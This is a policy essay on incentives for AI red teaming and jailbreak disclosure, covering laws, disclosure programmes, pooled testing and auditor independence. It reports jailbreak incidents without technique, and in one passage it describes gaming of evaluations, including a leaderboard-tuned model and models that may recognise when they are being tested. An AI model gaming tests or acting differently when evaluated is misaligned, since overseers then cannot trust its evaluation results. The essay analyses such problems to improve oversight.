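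New York requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It can fine a developer up to $3 million for a repeat violation, and a new office in its financial regulator can write further rules. Both states considered requiring outside audits but dropped the idea. An earlier draft of California's bill would have required annual audits, starting in 2030 so that the young AI auditing industry had time to grow, according to a California State Assembly analysis. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final version also left out audits.

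Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, and the law also sets rules for publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). An auditor could catch a developer that claimed to have run 200 tests but had run only 50. If the developer had promised only 50 in its framework, the auditor would have less to object to, because the auditor's job is to check compliance.

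### Europe and Washington

The EU comes closest to requiring red teaming. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, including "conducting and documenting adversarial testing". The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice sets out one way to comply. Under the code, developers must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The code also says they should give their testers enough time, computing power and access to the model.

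Developers that sign the code send a detailed report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office. They publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks, and can remove sensitive material from it. Requiring tests but keeping the results mostly confidential avoids two weaknesses of California's law, because developers don't choose which main dangers to test for and don't have to give their rivals the results. But outsiders depend on the AI Office to notice a poor test.

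The code is voluntary and Meta refused to sign it, but the duty in the AI Act still applies to Meta. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. Facing that fine, the developer in the earlier example would run the test even if it thought it had only a 1% chance of getting caught skipping it.

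The US federal government has relied on persuasion and on powers that Congress created for other purposes. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But in the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A single narrow jailbreak that helped with cyberattacks reportedly triggered the withdrawal, which cut Anthropic off from its customers within days of launch.

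*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew. It says the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and describes the arrangement as "like a secret regulatory regime". The threat of losing a launch could make a developer afraid of its own findings. But avoiding tests wouldn't protect the developer, because the government runs its own. A developer would rather find a flaw in time to fix it than hear about it from the NSA a week before release. The bigger problem is that the standard is unpublished, so developers can't prepare for it and the public can't tell whether officials apply it fairly.

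Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress to replace this with a statute. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how they would affect developers' incentive to red-team their models.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on what the evaluations covered.
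- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. A developer that brought thin evidence could have to wait, which makes weak testing costly even if nobody can measure effort directly.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could watch the testing. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

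Requiring approval gives the developer a reason to run the tests its model will pass, so the regulator would have to choose the tests or run some itself. None of the three bills has become law.

### Outside researchers

Unlike the developer, outside researchers lose nothing when a model turns out to have a flaw, and they may gain a reputation by finding one. But jailbreaking a model usually breaks the developer's terms of service, and the risk of a lawsuit or a lost account deters them.

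*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing work in the public interest. It also describes researchers who chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones because they were unsure how companies would react. This evidence came from informal conversations among people who had chosen to do such work anyway, so it leaves out anyone who was put off altogether and may understate the problem.

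"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes that developers make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue anyone who tested its models in good faith and followed its disclosure policy, which would normally include keeping a flaw confidential for about 90 days. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend such researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if it did. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers in advance so that companies couldn't favour those friendly to them.

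Longpre and colleagues' most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic both reserved "sole discretion" on that question, so a researcher whose results embarrassed the company had to trust it to judge fairly. A company's safe harbour also can't protect anyone from prosecution. Someone who gets an image model to produce illegal pictures, for example, may have committed a crime even if they did it to report the problem.

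Developers have adopted parts of this proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading an early draft. As of May 2026, Anthropic still decided for itself who qualified for protection, as its general bug bounty policy covered only those who had acted in good faith "in our sole determination". The policy also excluded jailbreaks from the programme and asked people who found one to report it by email instead.

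Anthropic has separate programmes for two kinds of jailbreak. One, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed information about biological threats. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. They may disclose that they take part, but they need permission to discuss any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has already fixed.

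Anthropic launched its programme for cyber jailbreaks when it brought Fable 5 back in July 2026. This programme pays nothing but is far more open. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers whose models it affects. They think Anthropic opened it because the government had just made it withdraw the model, not because cyber jailbreaks are less severe.

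Findings about biology arguably call for more caution than software flaws do. Software companies can patch a flaw once they hear about it, but there is no equally quick way to protect people from a new disease. That justifies keeping the dangerous text secret. It doesn't justify permanently forbidding any mention that the jailbreak existed, and it is a poor reason to leave other developers uninformed, since a jailbreak that Anthropic has fixed may still work on its competitors' weaker models.

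Along with the cyber programme, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a real attack, and how easy it is to discover. Anthropic can raise the resulting rating but can't lower it. A shared scale would make it harder for a company to dismiss a report. But Anthropic still assigns the scores, and a jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if it took months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. So researchers can make a finding look less serious by keeping it confidential.

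Researchers have fewer options elsewhere. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division either had no disclosure programme or excluded jailbreaks from it. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, as SpaceX's AI division was then called, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

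Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may be one reason companies ignore reports. If so, ignoring them is a poor defence, because the researcher keeps a copy and a company that received a warning and did nothing looks worse in court than one that acted on it.

They propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks year-round, grade them, and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. The researcher could publish after a limited period for repairs. They base the idea on a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Gleave runs an organisation that tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well but also works in the field he wants to expand. The proposal would help with flaws in released models but not with tests before release, which outsiders can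 run only if the developer invites them.

### When publication would help attackers

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered, during tests of models they had not yet released, that some of the cryptographic methods used to secure the internet have weaknesses, according to the companies' joint statement of 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). Few people would want the companies to publish these findings in full. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself, so no company can fix them with a patch. Users have to move to newer "post-quantum" encryption, which relies on different mathematics. The two companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

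The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". On 2 December the government warned the public to speed up the move. The companies have restricted access to the findings and aren't publishing their methods. They say there is no immediate threat.

It can make sense to announce a danger while withholding the details. Suppose a hostile government has a 5% chance each month of finding the weakness by itself, and that without a warning the move to new encryption takes 24 months. The government then has a 71% chance of finding the weakness before the move is complete. Now suppose a public warning makes it search harder, doubling its monthly chance to 10%, but also cuts the move to six months. Its chance of finding the weakness in time falls to 47%. If the warning shortened the move only to 12 months, the chance would be 72%, and the warning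 would have gained nothing. Publishing the method would give the government the weakness at once. These numbers are invented, but two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that secrecy won't hold for long.

Anthropic's earlier behaviour makes its explanation more believable. In July it published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes two new attacks on cryptographic algorithms. Neither affected any system in use. So the company seems to withhold such findings when publishing them would endanger someone, and not simply because they are bad news.

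Outsiders still have to take much on trust. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies named no affected algorithm, so people who rely on a particular one can't tell whether they are exposed. Official statements from the same day were also hard to reconcile. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but in a joint statement, it and two other federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Independent cryptographers could normally settle such a question, but they have nothing to examine.

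A regulator that hears about findings only from the companies it oversees may also come to share their views. It needs their cooperation, its staff may hope to work for them, and outsiders who haven't seen the findings can't point out what it has missed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks exists because of a very public dispute. If they are right, the programme shows the value of public pressure.

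The NSA has a further conflict of interest, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. It reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows to spy for more than five years before telling the company. Hackers obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw and published it in April 2017. A month later, criminals used it in the WannaCry attack, which hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Many of those computers did not have Microsoft's new patch installed. The NSA did warn the public about the cryptographic weaknesses, and sooner than the companies had expected, according to VandeHei.

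Confidential reporting also affected the decision to look, though not in the way economists' models would suggest. VandeHei reports that after the companies told the government about their progress, the administration asked them to pause this work, partly for fear that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all of them did. The companies argue in their statement that they test these abilities to learn what a model can do before release and to give defenders time. Both sides have a point, since weaknesses found in encryption can be used to attack systems as well as to protect them. But a developer that is asked to stop searching after it reports a finding learns that it can lose a research programme by reporting.

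The companies' statement gives no date for publishing the methods. A date set for after most users should have moved to the new encryption would protect those users now and let cryptographers check later whether the secrecy was necessary.

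## Shared standards and pooled testing

Disclosure rules change what a developer loses when it finds a flaw, but they do little for a developer that spends an extra month testing and loses customers to a rival that didn't. Two other remedies address that problem: a common minimum standard and pooled testing. A common standard requires every developer to do a certain amount of testing, so none can gain by doing less. Pooling lets developers split the cost of tests whose results all of them can use.

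### Why an unenforced standard changes nothing

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose between thorough and brief testing. Thorough testing costs a developer $6 million more, including the cost of delay. It leads to fixes worth $4 million to that developer and another $4 million to its rival, once the rival hears of the flaws. If only one tests thoroughly, its rival launches first and takes $3 million of its business. Each cell below shows A's payoff, then B's, in millions of dollars relative to what they earn if both test briefly.

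| | B tests thoroughly | B tests briefly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests thoroughly | 2, 2 | −5, 7 |
| A tests briefly | 7, −5 | 0, 0 |

A earns $5 million more by testing briefly, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both test briefly although each would be $2 million better off if both tested thoroughly.

If A and B sign a standard that calls for thorough testing but nobody checks whether they comply, the numbers in the table don't change, and neither does each developer's best choice. Suppose instead that a developer that tests briefly has a 30% chance of being caught and fined $20 million. This adds an average of $6 million to the cost of brief testing.

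| | B tests thoroughly | B tests briefly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tests thoroughly | 2, 2 | −5, 1 |
| A tests briefly | 1, −5 | −6, −6 |

Each developer now does better by testing thoroughly, whatever the other does. Since both comply, neither pays the fine. If the chance of getting caught fell to 20%, the average penalty would be only $4 million and both would go back to brief testing. Losing insurance or a government contract would work as well as a fine if it cost the developer more than $5 million on average.

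Developers that expect to compete for years might cooperate on testing without an enforcer. Suppose each tests thoroughly until the other cheats, and only briefly after that. Cheating brings in $7 million once, while cooperating brings in $2 million every round. Cooperation pays if each developer believes after every round that there is at least a 71% chance of another. But each must be able to see how thoroughly the other tested, which is hard even for a regulator. And a developer that thinks the next model could decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

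The pressure to test quickly is real. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives called for faster model testing and that the tests went ahead without proper security checks.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Its rivals didn't share this costly commitment, and Anthropic dropped it in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

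Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models, according to Futurism. He said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic calls this a "collective action problem" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if it paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". In the first table, Anthropic would be the developer that receives −5.

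The argument is sound up to a point, but Anthropic also wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before it ever had to pause to keep it. A rival deciding whether to trust the next voluntary pledge, from Anthropic or anyone else, could reasonably conclude that such pledges last until they become hard to keep. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic board member who preferred flexible responses to being tied "to the mast", but a binding commitment is useful because it stops a developer from changing its mind when it most wants to.

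Anthropic replaced the promise with commitments that depend on what its competitors do. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparably powerful model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that the model is safe. If it has strong evidence that all its close competitors can make such a case, it will match them, and delay its model until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match that safeguard, but won't necessarily delay its model.

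The commitment to match competitors could solve the prisoner's dilemma. If A and B each promise to test thoroughly provided the other does, and each can check, neither can get the $7 million for cheating. Their only options are to both test thoroughly and get $2 million each, or to both hold back and get nothing. But Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A common standard with outside inspection would supply that information, even if the inspectors could not punish anyone.

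The revision removed Anthropic's promise to stop training but kept its promise to test. The company still plans to publish risk reports every three to six months, and it wants its own red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. Dropping the pause may even have strengthened Anthropic's incentive to look for dangerous capabilities, because finding one under the old policy could have forced it to stop training. But such a finding now protects the public less, because the company has more freedom to carry on anyway. Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May 2026.

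### What developers can share the cost of

Pooling works best for things that cost a lot to build and little to reuse, such as a realistic simulated company network for testing a model's hacking skills. Suppose such a network costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. None would build it alone, but if they split the bill equally, each pays $2 million and comes out $2 million ahead.

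One developer might refuse to pay and wait for the results. If the other four go ahead, they pay $2.5 million each and still gain. They would also gain with a second free-rider, but not with a third, because the last two would have to pay $5 million each for something worth $4 million. The simplest fix is to give access only to those who pay. That is reasonable for a test network but much harder to justify for a finding, because withholding a dangerous jailbreak from a developer that hasn't paid also leaves its users exposed.

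Each developer would still have to test its own model, but pooling would lower the cost of doing so.

Several arrangements for sharing tests or findings already exist, and they differ in who pays and who sees the results.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who tests | Who sees the results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry group | Member companies | Each company, on its own models | Other members, in confidence |
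| OpenAI and Anthropic's 2025 exercise | Each company paid its own staff | Each company, on the other's models | The public |
| UK and US government institutes | Taxpayers | Mostly government staff | The developer and the government; sometimes the public |
| Independent auditors and evaluators | Developers or donors | Outside specialists | The developer; the public after any redactions |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal or misuse models, and worrying new capabilities. Confidentiality removes most of the bad publicity but not the fear of helping rivals, because the information goes to those rivals. The agreement covers only what members find,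 so a member that tests little has little to send and can still read what the others send. Outsiders can't see how much the members share.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as or better than its own Claude models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude models often declined to answer factual questions when unsure, up to 70% of the time in one test, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more wrong.

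A rival has an unusually strong motive to find problems, because the resulting bad publicity doesn't hurt it and may help it. It also brings tests that the developer hadn't thought of. However, the two companies might go easy on each other, each expecting the same treatment in return. The published results were critical enough to suggest that this didn't happen in 2025. But those models were already on sale, so the tests came too late to stop a launch. Giving a competitor an unreleased model would be much riskier for the developer.

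OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a more permanent arrangement, a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

### Governments as shared testers

A government institute can test several companies' unreleased models without showing any of them to a competitor. It can also use what it learns about testing one model when it tests the next. The UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, with an initial £100 million. Its US counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Late that year the two institutes jointly tested a new model from each company.

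The UK institute also makes its work available for free. In 2024 it released Inspect, software for running tests on AI models. In October 2026 it issued technical guidance on gaps in testing during training and evaluation (Daws, 2026, *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*).

Taxpayer funding means the public pays part of the cost of testing developers' products for risks. The institutes also mostly depend on developers' consent for access, and a developer could respond to free government testing by doing less of its own, thereby free-riding on the state instead of on rivals.

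### Three proposals for organising the work

Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 that red teamers from different organisations form a professional community focused on one kind of AI, such as language models. Its members would study cases together, publish good practice and spot attacks that worked on many companies' systems. Developers would share the cost, so small ones could use a team they couldn't afford alone. Brundage and colleagues left open how wide the community's scope should be and how it would handle trade secrets. They noted that these questions are linked, because companies in a highly competitive field such as self-driving cars have the most to learn from each other but also the most trade secrets to protect.

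In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) proposed a system, borrowed from computer security, for handling what tests find. Anyone who discovers that a model has a dangerous capability, whether a developer or an outside researcher, would report it to a coordinator in the US government. The coordinator would pass the report to groups of officials and others who could defend against that danger, such as public health agencies for a biological threat. Like the confidential channel in Ding's model, this would keep the findings from rivals. The proposal wouldn't fund the testing itself, so it complements pooled testing but can't replace it.

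Rehse and colleagues offered the most detailed answer on who should pay. The developer would pay for everything, as companies pay for their own financial audits. An independent organiser would recruit red teamers to attack a model and separate "validators" to judge whether each result was really harmful. Red teamers would earn more for severe or new findings.

This gives developers a reason to look for flaws before submitting a model. Suppose the organiser pays $50,000 for each new flaw. A developer whose model has 40 flaws that the testers can find will pay $2 million. If it finds and fixes 30 of them beforehand, it will pay $500,000, saving $1.5 million in rewards. Because developers pay for each flaw found, no developer with a flawed model would volunteer, so the scheme would have to be compulsory. Rehse and colleagues suggest cheap loans or grants for small companies that couldn't afford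 it.

### How nuclear operators police one another

The most often cited precedent for industry self-policing is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which US nuclear operators set up in 1979 after Three Mile Island. Every US operator belongs to it and pays dues. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff borrowed from other companies. The team spends weeks watching how people work, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

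INPO keeps the ratings confidential, so operators can be frank with inspectors without their problems being reported in the press. But at an annual meeting, it shows the companies' chief executives how everyone's plants scored. *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees's 1994 book on INPO, describes how much the executives at the bottom of the list disliked this. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums, so a bad score costs a company money.

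INPO has no power to close a plant, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on the job. INPO had warned the owner about the plant for years with little effect. After the shutdown, INPO sent the company's board a scathing report, and the two top executives soon left. So peer pressure was much more effective once the regulator had acted.

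US nuclear plants became much more reliable after 1979. The typical plant had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. INPO accounts for only part of this improvement, because the NRC also tightened its rules over the same period and operators gained experience.

AI lacks several of the conditions that helped INPO. When INPO began, power companies mostly sold electricity in their own regions at prices set by regulators, so a company lost nothing by helping another run its reactor safely. AI developers compete for the same customers. Competition may matter less than this suggests, since Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety did not get worse at US plants after electricity markets opened to competition, and improved on some measures. But a reactor loses income whenever it shuts down, so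 safe operation also protected profits, whereas an AI developer can lose income by holding back a launch.

The nuclear industry also had a regulator that could shut down any plant. The voluntary US framework gives officials no such power over AI, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes. Officials have still found other ways to hold models back. AI developers have no mutual insurer to charge them more for a bad rating. Specialists also still disagree about what a good red-teaming exercise involves, whereas nuclear inspectors knew what a well-run plant looked like.

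### The 2026 plans for self-regulation

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027 (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). It would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

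The AI companies' plan is modeled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. Federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. The AI companies' plan has no government oversight, and nobody has yet said what the new authority could do to a member that broke the rules. If it could do nothing, the first payoff table would apply.

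Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a separate agreement with the White House, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in September. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reports that it came with no means of enforcement. In December the six companies accepted deadlines, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Each should form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and set minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

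Dates make it easier than it was in September to see who has kept a promise. But if each company writes its own minimum, there is no common one, and a company can still gain by setting its minimum low. The agreement would change companies' incentives more if they believed the government would punish laggards by other means. Such punishment is plausible, since the government made Anthropic withdraw two models in June.

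### Testing for the same things

If all developers use the same tests, they may all miss the same flaws. Suppose five red teams each have a 50% chance of finding a certain flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is about 97% if their methods differ enough to make their results independent, but could be as low as 50% if they all use the same method. Brundage and colleagues worried that shared red teaming could lead to this uniformity and to "a false sense of security".

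A standard can limit how much it narrows testing by setting a minimum and leaving the rest open. It could, for instance, require developers to spend a fifth of their testing time on dangers outside the common list. Paying red teamers extra for new kinds of findings, as Rehse and colleagues suggest, would also encourage broader searches. Testing might not be more varied without a standard, because developers under pressure might each search only briefly.

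Developers may also train their models to pass the test. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. In 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned version of Llama 4 on a popular chatbot leaderboard, where it ranked much higher than the version the public could download. The leaderboard measured popularity rather than safety, but a mandatory safety test would create a similar temptation.

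The usual defence is to keep the questions secret and change them often. Developers can still share testing tools and general methods, but somebody else has to hold the questions and run the final test, which favours a government institute or an independent organiser over an industry library. This defence won't help much if a model can recognise from other clues that it is being tested.

### Auditors who need the work

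An auditor has a reason to please the developer that chooses and pays it. Rehse and colleagues want the organiser to be independent, but they base their proposal on financial auditing, where companies choose and pay their own auditors. In one of that system's famous failures, Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts while earning millions of dollars from the company for other work.

To fix this, developers could pay into a central fund and have no say in who audits them. There is good evidence for this approach from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These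 auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories responded by polluting less.

Assigning auditors at random requires enough of them to choose from. Anthropic acknowledges that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for reviewing its risk reports. Under its policy, reviewers can't have a financial interest in the company and shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for revenue. But Anthropic picks the reviewers. A review is compulsory only if a report covers a model able to speed up research dramatically and contains enough redactions, and Anthropic decides whether there are enough.

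The pool of experts is small, too. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of the plans for the standards authority, lists Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano among the possible scientific advisers, some of whom had not yet been approached. Barnes founded METR, and Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and advises CAISI. Both know the subject very well, but if the same few people write the standards, run the tests and advise the government, they are less likely to notice one another's mistakes.

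### What competition law allows

Competitors that meet to discuss safety can end up agreeing not to compete. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the arrangement. Any common standard carries this risk, because a group that sets a minimum can easily agree not to exceed it.

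Sharing a jailbreak or a testing method is unlikely to cause much legal trouble, because it helps companies make better products. Sharing research plans or launch dates is riskier, and Brundage and colleagues, who warned about this, advised companies to specify what their staff may exchange. An agreement to slow down development would be the hardest to defend in the US. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that price competition would endanger the public, holding that under competition law an industry may not decide that competition itself is unsafe.

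Lawmakers can remove much of the antitrust uncertainty. In 2015 the US Congress exempted companies from antitrust law when they share information about cyber threats for security purposes. A similar exemption could cover AI test results but not prices, launch dates or research plans. Without one, a cautious company lawyer may advise sharing nothing, and companies that would rather keep their results private can use competition law as a respectable excuse.

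### Rules written by the leaders, and developers outside them

Companies that write a standard will probably write one they can meet. A $10 million testing requirement is 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $10 billion, and 20% for one with $50 million. 李 reports fears that the planned authority could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open models, which might have little say in standards that later apply to them. Meta and many of these developers would fall outside the first round of evaluations.

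Tying the requirements to what a model can do would spare most small companies the cost, because few of them build models capable of helping with a serious cyberattack. A start-up that does build one should still have to meet the requirements, since the harm to victims doesn't depend on the developer's size. It would also help to give customers, academics and smaller developers seats on the body that sets the standards.

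Leaving developers out creates the opposite problem. In the earlier example, two developers both test thoroughly and gain $2 million each. If a third developer outside the standard tests briefly, launches first and takes $3 million of business from each of them, each is $1 million worse off than if nobody had a standard, and they will want to leave or weaken it. If the outsider can take only $1 million from each, they are still better off with the standard. A standard therefore doesn't need to cover every developer, only those that could take a lot of business from its members.

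Large customers could push some of the remaining developers to join. If banks, hospitals and governments bought only from certified developers, a company that stayed out would lose more in sales than it saved on testing. This would work less well on developers whose models anyone can download for free, or whose customers are mostly in another country.

Nuclear operators faced the same problem in 1986, when the Chernobyl disaster damaged the reputation of plants with no connection to the Soviet Union. Three years later, operators from around the world, including Soviet ones, set up an international version of INPO and began inspecting one another's plants. They cooperated despite the Cold War, but they were not competing for one another's customers.
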